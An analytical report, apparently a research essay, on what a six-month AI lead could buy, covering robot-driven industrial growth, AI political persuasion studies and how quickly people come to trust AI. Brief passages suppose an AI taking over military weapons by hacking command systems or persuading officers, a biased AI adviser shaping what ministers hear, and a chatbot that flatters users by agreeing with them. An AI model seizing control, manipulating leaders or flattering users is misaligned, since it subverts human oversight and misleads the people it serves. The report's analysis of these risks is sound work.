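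Major weapons can take longer still. The US Navy laid the keel of the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* in November 2009 and commissioned the ship in July 2017, 92 months later. Crash programmes are faster, but even with wartime priority and a vast budget, the Manhattan Project took about three years, from the summer of 1942 to the first atomic test in July 1945. That is about two and a half years longer than a six-month lead would last.

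### Robots that build robots

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) consider what would happen if AI and robots took over the building from people. Once robots can do every physical job, they can make more robots, which can make still more. Davidson and Hadshar call this runaway growth an industrial explosion. They expect it to begin after the comparable runaway growth in AI software and to go more slowly at first, because machines take longer to copy than programs do.

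The first gains might come before the robots, because an AI could watch manual workers through phones or other sensors, advise each of them in real time and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a gain of about 2 times from bringing ordinary workers closer to the level of the best, 3 times from doing the same for firms, and 2 times from office workers moving to manual jobs. These multiply to 12, which they round to "about 10X".

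This stage interests anyone with a short lead because it needs almost no construction. But it needs millions of people to change jobs or accept instructions from a machine. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that regulation and limits on how quickly people can adapt would slow it. Top firms also owe part of their advantage to better equipment, which advice alone can't supply. A tenfold gain within six months seems very unlikely, though a smaller gain in a few well-run factories would be possible.

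Davidson and Hadshar expect that when robots take over, their number will at first double in about a year. They reach this estimate in two ways.

The first starts from what factories produce. If a factory worth $1 billion makes $1 billion of new factories and machines every year, the stock of factories doubles in a year. More generally,

doubling time = value of the equipment and buildings ÷ value they add in a year.

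In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would take about two years to produce output worth as much as that capital. (Davidson and Hadshar write "bn" for both figures, evidently by mistake, but the ratio is the same.) Better management by AI might cut the time by a factor of 2 to 4, to between six months and a year. They ignore the cost of human labour, but argue that running factories day and night would more than make up for it. The calculation also treats all manufactured goods, including food, as if they could be turned into new factories.

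The second estimate is of how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock would do three times as much work, and one as good as the best workers would do twice as much again, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000 to build, it would pay for itself in about five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the same kind of payback argument to suggest that doubling times measured in months are possible if factory construction doesn't cause delays.

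Davidson and Hadshar think the cost of building factories would slow the growth of the robot population. Today's robot prices are based on spreading a factory's building cost over many years, but a robot population that doubled every five months would need new factories within weeks, at enormous cost. Accounting for this raises the estimated doubling time to between one and two years. Robot makers would then save on human designers and managers, whose work AI would do, which lowers the estimate to about a year or less. Davidson and Hadshar give the second method less weight than the first.

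The main text puts the first doubling "on the order of a year", but the appendix ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades". For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Both estimates are too slow to help someone whose lead ends in six months, but the difference between them could matter a lot to a country with a lead of two or three years.

Later doublings should be faster, because robots get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Davidson and Hadshar think the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. They suggest that the doubling time would eventually reach a limit of days or weeks, by analogy with fruit flies, which have brains and can double their numbers in days. If the doubling time fell to four weeks, a six-month lead would allow six and a half doublings, giving the leader about 90 times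 as many robots as a rival that had started with the same number. A short lead might therefore be far more valuable late in an industrial explosion than at the start.

### A check from the whole economy

A more recent estimate, in Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), avoids the problem of the bakery. It uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from all the others. Steelmakers, for example, buy ore and electricity, and machine makers buy steel. From these figures, Binder calculates the fastest rate at which a fully automated economy could reproduce everything it needs, using 2017 production methods and no new inventions.

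His answer is a doubling about once a year, or in well under two years if new factories take time to build. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, from the longer technical series on this model, gives growth rates of 0.63 to 0.68 a year for machines that run around the clock, with construction delays included. That means a doubling every 12 to 13 months. If people consumed half the output instead of reinvesting it, the doubling time would be 20 months.

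Yearly doubling is the speed of an economy already devoted to making machines, and today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow that fast. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the transition. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because it starts from a low level. Energy, which every industry needs, takes about four years after full automation to double and roughly two more to double again. So the yearly doubling begins only after a transition several times longer than a typical AI lead.

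It might take longer still if either of two objections is right. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, one reader argued that advanced chips could be the bottleneck because their supply chain is complex and slow to expand. The author replied that chips are a small share of the equipment a growing economy needs, but admitted that he had not studied them in detail. The economists Jones and Tonetti argue more broadly that tasks that stay hard to automate are weak links that limit total output.

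Binder answers the weak-link objection by arguing that people freed from other work could do the remaining tasks. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. Moving people between jobs works better over a decade than over six months, because a lorry driver can't retrain as a chip engineer that quickly.

### What needs little or no construction

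Some kinds of physical power avoid most of these delays. Ukraine's production of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, began in small workshops with no traditional factories and passed 2 million a year. Because drones can be made this way, Denain and Rivière expect their output to respond to a surge in demand faster than the output of humanoid robots. They think 100 to 200 million drones a year worldwide is achievable by the end of 2030.

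At the 2025 rate, the world makes about 8 million drones in six months without expanding production. Most are not weapons, and other customers want them, but a rich buyer could acquire many during a short lead. Reassigning a factory that already makes drones may take little more than a new contract, whereas converting a car plant to make robots takes most of a year.

Cyber operations need even less, because the attacker's main tool is software and the data centres to run it already exist. Binder notes that the US government was worried enough about this danger to put temporary export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a few days after its release. A cyberattack could disable a rival's factories or power supply within hours if the rival's systems had unrepaired weaknesses. But it couldn't give the attacker new factories, and the victim would start repairs at once.

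The largest exception is the weapons that armed forces already have, such as the drones and missiles that Agent-4 aims in Veld's scenario. Nobody has to wait for a factory to build these, but getting control of them takes time. Governments own nearly all of them, so a company or an AI would have to break into the systems that command them or persuade the people who give the orders.

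## How quickly can AI change political opinions, and how long do the changes last?

An AI can shift the average opinion of a group of strangers in about 15 minutes, but most of the shift is gone ten months later. The best evidence for both findings comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026). The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people.

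In three of the experiments, each participant rated a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated it again. Nobody told participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The percentage-point effect is how much further the persuaded group's average rating moved than the control group's. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

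The humans were experienced persuaders. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters chose the policy statements themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

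| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with a tool that let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The first four gaps in the table compare people with the AI's average over three experiments, and the last uses the coaching experiment alone. Compared with the AI in the same experiment, debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after, but they improved by only one point themselves, which could easily be chance.

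So AI already changes more minds than the best human persuaders do, at least in typed conversations between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test experienced politicians, negotiators or salespeople, who might do better than debaters.

### Winning by volume

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI models wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made the models write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the models' advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

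Hackenburg and colleagues think the explanation is the number of factual claims. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number did, and participants could hardly tell which partners were giving them false information.

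The number of claims clearly matters, but it doesn't seem to explain everything. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 54 per cent, or only 1.6 claims, so they still made fewer than five per conversation. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many and did no better. The debaters seem to have persuaded people more with each claim, or made up for the shortage in some other way.

Earlier work found a similar pattern. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. The conversations averaged nine minutes. Each additional claim a model made was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible.

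Asking a model for more facts is not a dependable way to make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested the same instructions on four models and found no overall benefit. Three of the models became slightly more persuasive, but the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 17 points to 13. These points are the rise in the share of people who support a policy, so they aren't comparable with the averages above.

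If volume is the main advantage, there may not be much room to increase it. Six or seven replies of 294 words come to about 1,900 words, which an adult reading 240 words a minute needs eight minutes to read. The conversation lasts 14 minutes and the person also has to type, so a faster model couldn't fit in much more. A cleverer model would face the same limit, but it could choose better claims, and future gains may come from that.

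### Does the leading developer have the most persuasive AI?

A six-month lead in general capability may give little extra persuasive power. Chen and colleagues ran two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. One issue was whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower university fees that US states charge residents. The best of the first four models (Claude Sonnet 4) raised support for this by 22 points, and the worst (Grok 4) raised it by 19. A campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5 points, though part of the difference may be because a conversation holds people's attention for longer.

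In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, probably of equal size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also took a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and added a second model that picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

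This weakens the argument that a leader could win by persuasion. Someone without a frontier model could train an open one to argue for the other side, and the two might largely cancel out. However, data collection for the debater experiments ended in May 2026, before Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out, and a future model might persuade people in a way that nobody can copy for six months. So far, which model people talk to has affected their opinions much less than whether they talk to one at all.

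### How the effect fades

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants to rate the same policy statements again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments did, five to ten months after their conversations (median ten). Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points, about 14 per cent of the original. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

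The 1.9-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3 points. The researchers registered the main experiments in advance, but not the follow-up. People who had talked to AI were about as likely to return for the follow-up as people who had talked to humans, though, so the comparison between the two looks fair.

Studies with shorter follow-ups found that more of the effect remained. In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in a *Nature* commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, that about a third of the effect on support for election candidates remained after a month.

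It is tempting to describe the decay with a half-life, as for a radioactive substance. If an effect halves every h months, the share left after t months is

share left = 2^(−t/h).

No single half-life, h, fits both results. For 40 per cent of the effect to be left after one month, h must be about 0.76 months, or 23 days. But then only 0.01 per cent would be left after ten months, and 12.9 points would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point. For 14 per cent to be left after ten months, h must be about 3.5 months, but then 82 per cent would be left after one month.

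| Time since the conversation | Left with a half-life of 23 days | Left with a half-life of 3.5 months | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 40% | 82% | 36–42% |
| 6 months | 0.4% | 31% | not measured |
| 10 months | 0.01% | 14% | about 14% |

More plausibly, most of the effect fades within weeks and a small part lasts. If 14 per cent of the effect is permanent and the rest has a half-life of about two and a half weeks, 40 per cent is left after one month, 16 per cent after three months and 14 per cent after ten.

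This is only an illustration, because two measurements can't determine a curve, and these come from studies with different models, issues and lengths of conversation. If the studies are roughly comparable, the share left after six months is probably between 14 and 40 per cent. Out of 12.9 points, that would be about 2 to 5 points, more likely near the bottom of the range.

For someone with a six-month AI lead, the timing of persuasion matters at least as much as its effectiveness. Changes in opinion that the AI produces in the first month have mostly faded by the sixth. If a decision the leader wants to influence falls within those six months, it would be better to wait until shortly before then to persuade people.

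All these results concern a single conversation on an issue, or close to it. An AI that talks to the same person every week might renew the effect each time, or the person might get bored of it. Hackenburg and colleagues leave this open. *Dynamic Persuasion* by Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), a study of partisan media, suggests the question may also be very hard to settle. The study found that the effect of one short article or video clip could last up to a week, but detecting a cumulative effect from several would have required an unrealistic number of participants.

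### Signatures and donations

Fading matters less if the person acts before the effect of the conversation wears off. For example, a signature on a petition still counts after the signer has lost interest.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations with an AI could persuade people to sign real petitions on issues such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The 14,779 participants gave 17,950 responses across two experiments, and their conversations averaged seven minutes. To sign, they had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI's persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

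The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Instructing the AI to provide information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures (16 points). Letting the AI mix all the strategies worked best (24 points). The AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, but the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters.

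A political actor in a hurry might therefore do better to mobilise its supporters than to convert opponents. Signing a petition, messaging a legislator or donating to a campaign takes a person only a few minutes. But an AI that can get someone to sign a petition may not be able to get them to join a strike or a march, which takes more effort.

One success also does not make the next one easier. In the debater study's fourth experiment, an AI or a professional canvasser asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the participants another £1 and the same choice, and neither earlier conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

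### Persuading an electorate of 100 million

How many conversations would it take to move a whole country by one point? If each conversation is with a different person, then

conversations = electorate × desired average shift ÷ effect per conversation.

With the immediate effect of 12.9 points, shifting an electorate of 100 million by one point would take about 8 million conversations just before the vote (100 million × 1 ÷ 12.9). If the conversations take place ten months earlier, the effect falls to 1.9 points and the same shift takes about 53 million conversations, more than half the size of the electorate. The confidence interval around 1.9 points gives a range of 30 million to 250 million conversations, and the upper end exceeds the number of people in the electorate.

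Eight million 14-minute conversations would take about 1.8 million hours. Spread over 30 days, that is an average of roughly 2,500 conversations at a time, which a leading AI developer could easily run. Finding 8 million people willing to talk for that long would be harder.

A one-point change in opinion on an issue doesn't mean a one-point change in an election, because people hold their views about candidates more firmly than their views about policy details. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models that argued for candidates before elections in three countries. In the United States, talking to a pro-Harris AI raised the share of people who said they would vote for her by 2.1 points, and a pro-Trump AI raised his by 1.4. In Canada, the gains were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and up to 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre.

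Based on the US figures, raising a candidate's stated support by one point would take 47 to 71 million conversations just before the vote, compared with 14 to 20 million based on the Canadian figures. If these effects also shrank to a third within a month, a US campaign that held its conversations a month before the vote would need more of them than there are voters. These estimates rely on what people told researchers they would do, and some of those people won't vote.

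The estimate may understate the AI's influence, because a campaign wouldn't pick people at random. In the debater study, 48 per cent of participants who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI. Vargiu and Nai report that the most persuasive set-up in the *Science* study could move people by an estimated 16 points on average, and by 26 points among those who disagreed at first. At 26 points, about 4 million conversations would be enough for an issue. But the same set-up also made the AI less accurate, which opponents and journalists could attack.

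### Getting people to talk

The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that reaching more people is usually a better way to increase a message's total effect than making it more persuasive. The total effect is the number of people who see the message times its average effect on each of them. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

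The debater study's results on opinions fit this well. AI shifted opinions less than twice as far as the human experts did, so a human campaign with twice the audience would have had at least as large an immediate effect. AI's effect on donations was more than three times the canvassers', so the canvassers would have needed a bit over three times the audience to match it. AI's bigger advantage is that it can talk to thousands of people at once, if they want to talk to it.

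Most people don't reply to a campaign's AI assistant, judging by the 2026 US campaigns. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, had an AI assistant text voters it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that more than 1.1 million people received the texts and just over 10,000, about 1 per cent, answered. Even if everyone who answered had a full conversation and moved by 12.9 points, the average shift among all those texted would be about 0.12 points. Taylor won easily, and nobody appears to have measured whether the assistant made any difference.

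Another firm's results look similar. Vector Political, which sells AI texting, told NPR in *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms* (2026) that it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. It said 5 to 10 per cent of people reply, and 10 to 20 per cent of those go on to exchange ten or more texts. If so, between one in 200 and one in 50 recipients has a conversation anything like those in the experiments. The figures come from a firm selling the service, so the true rates are probably no higher.

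If people answered 1 per cent of texts, 8 million conversations would take about 800 million texts, or eight for every voter in the country. That assumes people answer the eighth text as readily as the first. A voter in Ohio told NPR that she already got up to five political messages a day and found them very annoying.

By the end of October, a growing number of midterm campaigns were using AI agents that could each hold thousands of conversations a day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Many of these were meant mainly to find out what voters cared about. Hedrih's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy* (2026) describes two experiments that put the price of AI persuasion at $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, so cost isn't the main obstacle. But traditional methods currently reach large numbers of people more effectively, Hedrih also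 found.

The experiments avoid this problem by paying people to take part. Because they assigned conversation partners at random, they are good evidence that talking with an AI changes minds once people engage with it. They don't show how many people would engage without being paid, or how those who would ignore the invitation might react if they accepted it. In a real campaign, voters also hear from rival campaigns, friends and family. The conversations in the experiments were typed, so an AI that speaks might be more or less persuasive.

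A rich actor could also pay people to have these conversations. Participants in the debater study earned about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for a 14-minute conversation. At that rate, 8 million conversations would cost about £22 million if 8 million people accepted, though it would be hard to keep secret.

Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics, so a leading AI company may not need to text or pay anyone to reach them. The company also decides which positions its chatbot will argue for. It would have exposure that campaigns lack from the first day of its lead. But its users came for help with something else, and they might stop trusting the chatbot once it began to take sides, even if it argued well.

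## How quickly do the public and leaders come to trust a new source of advice?

"Trust" in an AI can mean at least three things. Use is whether people consult the AI, reliance is whether they follow a particular answer, and general trust is how dependable they say AI is in polls. Even people who use a chatbot every day may not take its advice on politics. Use can grow a lot in six months, reliance can begin in the first conversation, and general trust takes years to change.

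### Use has grown faster than trust

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than four years later, the company passed one billion active users across all its products, according to CTV News. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reports that ChatGPT alone had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by early December 2026. ChatGPT can gain many users during a short lead. It added 200 million weekly users between August 2025 and February 2026, according to Itdaily's *ChatGPT reaches 900 million weekly active users*.

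People also do more with a chatbot once they have it. Six months after signing up, ChatGPT users send 50 per cent more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

Opinions of AI have changed much less. The table compares ChatGPT use among US adults, from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), with the share who are extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable, from *State of the Facts 2026* (AP-NORC, 2026), a poll by a US research centre.

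| Year | Have used ChatGPT | Extremely or very confident in AI information |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18% | 5% |
| 2024 | 23% | 5% |
| 2025 | 34% | no figure |
| 2026 | 44% | 9% |

Use rose by 26 points in three years, while high confidence rose by only four. The share with little or no confidence took two years to fall from 64 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that use grew faster than trust. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research something rose from 37 to 51 per cent, while the share who thought they could trust it most or almost all of the time stayed at about 21 per cent.

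Americans have not come to like AI more as their use of it has grown. AP-NORC found that the share who expect it to do more to help than to hurt society fell from 22 to 14 per cent in a year.

### News and voting

Few people use chatbots for politics. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), part of its yearly worldwide survey of news audiences, found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7 to 10 per cent in a year, though Press Gazette notes that it did not rise in Britain or the United States. Only 1 per cent of people called AI their main source of news.

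In the Reuters Institute survey, 44 per cent of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17 per cent of non-users and 20 per cent of all respondents. People who already trust AI are more likely to start using it, so this gap does not show that trust will grow as more people try chatbots. Even if use does create trust, trust across the whole population would rise slowly. The three percentages imply that about 11 per cent of respondents were users. If that share doubled, and the new users came to trust chatbots as much as today's users do, overall trust would rise only from 20 to about 23 per cent.

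Americans were also wary of asking AI about the midterm elections of November 2026. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, 21 per cent had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10 per cent to decide whom to vote for (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In the same poll, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a May survey in which 15 per cent of respondents were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68 per cent for news articles.

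One in ten is still a large number of voters in a close election. The polls cover only people who ask a chatbot about politics, but a biased chatbot could also slip politics into answers about taxes or health.

### How researchers measure reliance

Psychologists have a standard way to measure how far people follow advice. A volunteer makes an estimate, hears an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is

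weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (adviser's estimate − first estimate).

Suppose an official guesses that 40 per cent of voters support a bill, an adviser says 60 per cent, and the official settles on 50. She moved 10 points towards the adviser's estimate, which was 20 points away, so the weight she gave the advice is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it completely.

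Two well-known studies from before chatbots were common seem to disagree about how people treat advice from machines. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to guess a stranger's weight from a photograph, then showed them all the same advice. On average, people moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from other people. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let some people watch a statistical model make forecasts before they chose whether to bet on the model or on a human forecaster. Those who had seen the model's mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even when it had done better than the human.

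The two results are consistent if people start out trusting a machine and then trust it less after seeing it make errors. Logg and her colleagues gave their volunteers no feedback on whether the advice was right. They also found that national security professionals gave an algorithm less weight than ordinary people did, and made worse forecasts as a result. This is weak evidence that experienced officials would be harder to win over than the public.

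Experiments with chatbots support this reading. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The researchers secretly told some AI advisers to argue for the right answer in the first four conversations and others to argue for the wrong one. They counted how often each kind of adviser persuaded people in the fifth.

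When people learned the correct answer after every conversation, they followed the adviser with a good record 67 per cent of the time and the one with a bad record 21 per cent of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the always-wrong adviser 48 per cent of the time and the always-right one 38 per cent. People relied heavily on the AI from the start, and only evidence of its mistakes made them rely on it less. In the experiment that compared AI with human advisers, people followed the AI 83 per cent of the time and the humans 65 per cent.

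So people may come to rely on a new AI within minutes, and stop after seeing it make a few errors. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) also found that visible errors affected people's trust in an adviser, and their willingness to return, more than the way an AI stepped in to correct them. A biased adviser would more easily keep its influence in politics, where nobody gives people the correct answers after each conversation. But the volunteers in these experiments were answering probability puzzles, with little at stake and no party loyalties involved, so they were probably easier to sway than a voter on abortion or a minister on the budget.

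### Trusted advice can change nothing

High trust doesn't guarantee influence over what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. People rated ChatGPT far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

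People seem to have approved of the AI partly because it agreed with them. It endorsed what the person wanted to do in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the human advisers, and people thought an adviser less manipulative when it agreed with them. When the researchers asked the same model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, but the amounts it suggested to people averaged about £37.

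Nobody had told this AI to increase donations, so the experiment doesn't contradict the earlier one, in which an AI tried to raise money and succeeded. But it suggests that trust can be hard to turn into influence. An adviser who always agrees with people doesn't change their decisions, and may lose some of the goodwill gained by agreeing if they start to disagree.

### Fox News took years

The spread of Fox News shows how long a new source of political information can take to affect elections. The channel went on air in October 1996, a month before a presidential election, but people could watch it only where the local cable company carried it. By 2000, it was available on cable in about a fifth of US towns.

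The economists DellaVigna and Kaplan used this uneven spread to measure the channel's influence. *The Fox News Effect* (2007) compares how the vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in more than 9,000 towns with and without Fox News. Republicans gained an extra 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points where the channel was available, or roughly 200,000 votes nationwide. The shift was small, but George W. Bush won the presidency by carrying Florida by 537 votes.

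The effect grew along with the audience. In *Bias in Cable News*, Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) used a different method, based on the channel's position in each cable line-up, and estimated that Fox News added about half a point to the Republican share of the presidential vote in 2000 and more than six points in 2008. So a new source of advice can decide a close election within four years, though Fox News took twelve years to have a big effect.

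An AI company in 2026 is already past much of the delay that Fox News faced, because its chatbot is on people's phones. It could gain political influence much faster than Fox News did, although Fox News viewers had at least chosen to watch political news.

### How leaders use AI

Some ministers and generals already ask chatbots for advice. In March 2025 *New Scientist* obtained the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used chatbots for a second opinion. In October 2025 Major General William Taylor, who commanded the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters that he and "Chat" had become "really close lately". All three used chatbots, and perhaps relied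 on them, but nobody has shown that a chatbot changed any of their major decisions.

Institutions took about as long as individuals. The US Defense Department gave its staff a Google chatbot in December 2025, three years after the launch of ChatGPT. A month later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that staff would also get Grok, xAI's chatbot. He wanted the leading models on every network in the department, including classified ones. A company whose chatbot officials already use might introduce a new model even faster, because it can replace the model behind the chatbot without asking officials to adopt anything new. Security checks could slow this down on classified networks.

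Officials can also rely on AI without knowing it, or without checking. In 2025 police in England's West Midlands supported a ban on Israeli fans at a football match in Birmingham. Their evidence included an earlier match in England that an AI tool had made up. As in the laboratory, the police relied on the AI readily until somebody exposed its mistake, but here the mistake had consequences for a human official, the chief constable, who left his post in January 2026. Such a case gives other officials a reason to be more careful, at least about facts that a journalist can look up.

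### Will AIs be like technical advisers?

Some sceptics expect even a very capable AI to have only as much political influence as a technical adviser has now. Governments have long depended on economists, scientists and generals who know far more than the ministers they advise. Many of these experts have biases, such as a habit of exaggerating the threats they study. They influence decisions, but politicians weigh their advice against other experts' views, party interests and public opinion, and often reject it. Democracies have survived when politicians trusted experts too much or too little.

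The sceptics allow for one exception. Leaders may have to defer to the AI on almost everything if events move too fast for them to understand their choices, even when rival advisers explain them, and if doing nothing would be disastrous. The AI would then have great power even if it were not especially persuasive.

Those who worry more about AI advisers reply that the comparison leaves out how much more of a politician's daily work an AI could do. A human adviser writes a paper and attends a meeting, but an AI assistant might also summarise the other advisers' papers, sort the minister's email and draft the replies, so it could influence what the minister hears as well as what she thinks of it. Copies of the same biased model could also work in hundreds of offices, whereas a biased economist works in one. And a politician who regretted ignoring the AI's warning about a failing bridge may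 be slow to ignore it when it warns her that a long-serving aide is disloyal.

The disagreement depends mostly on who checks the advice. Human experts have limited power partly because politicians can check their advice with other people. If those people use the same AI as the politician, their opinion is not independent. If they use a rival's AI, that AI may catch the first one's errors, if it is good enough and the politician hears about them. The leads of late 2026 are short enough for a rival's AI to do this. During a lead of six months or more, a politician might have to choose between the best available advice and advice she can check.

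### How long does it take to test an adviser?

A careful leader would want to see a record of success first. Suppose a minister thinks that a new adviser is equally likely to be excellent, meaning right 80 per cent of the time, or ordinary, meaning right 60 per cent of the time. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that the adviser is excellent by 80 ÷ 60, or 1.33. Each mistake multiplies them by 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5. If the adviser really is excellent and makes the usual number of mistakes, the odds reach 20 to 1 after n answers, where

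1.33^(0.8n) × 0.5^(0.2n) = 20.

This gives an n of about 33. If the minister learns every day whether one piece of advice was right, she needs about a month. If she learns once a week, she needs seven and a half months, which is longer than a six-month lead, and if she learns once a month, nearly three years.

The numbers are invented, and the volunteers who worked with Jones and colleagues did not wait for 33 answers. Still, the example suggests why an AI could earn a careful official's trust in scheduling or intelligence summaries well before it earned it in strategy. Some advice also never has a clear result. A leader who calls an early election on the AI's advice and wins might have won anyway, and if she rejects the advice, nobody finds out whether it was good.

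When experts can check an AI's work directly, a government doesn't need to trust the AI. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published an internal model's results on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The proofs were in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Three days later the US standards agency said in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

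Governments acted just as fast on a more worrying discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI had each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and they told the US government before announcing them in a joint statement on 5 December. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The response took weeks rather than days if the companies had told officials some weeks earlier, but even that is very fast for a government. The move to newer standards will take longer, and the two companies plan to switch in the first half of 2027.

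Ministers could rely on their own agencies, which had earned their trust over decades, instead of judging the mathematics or the AI themselves. But no agency can confirm in a week that advice to sack a finance minister is "new and valid".

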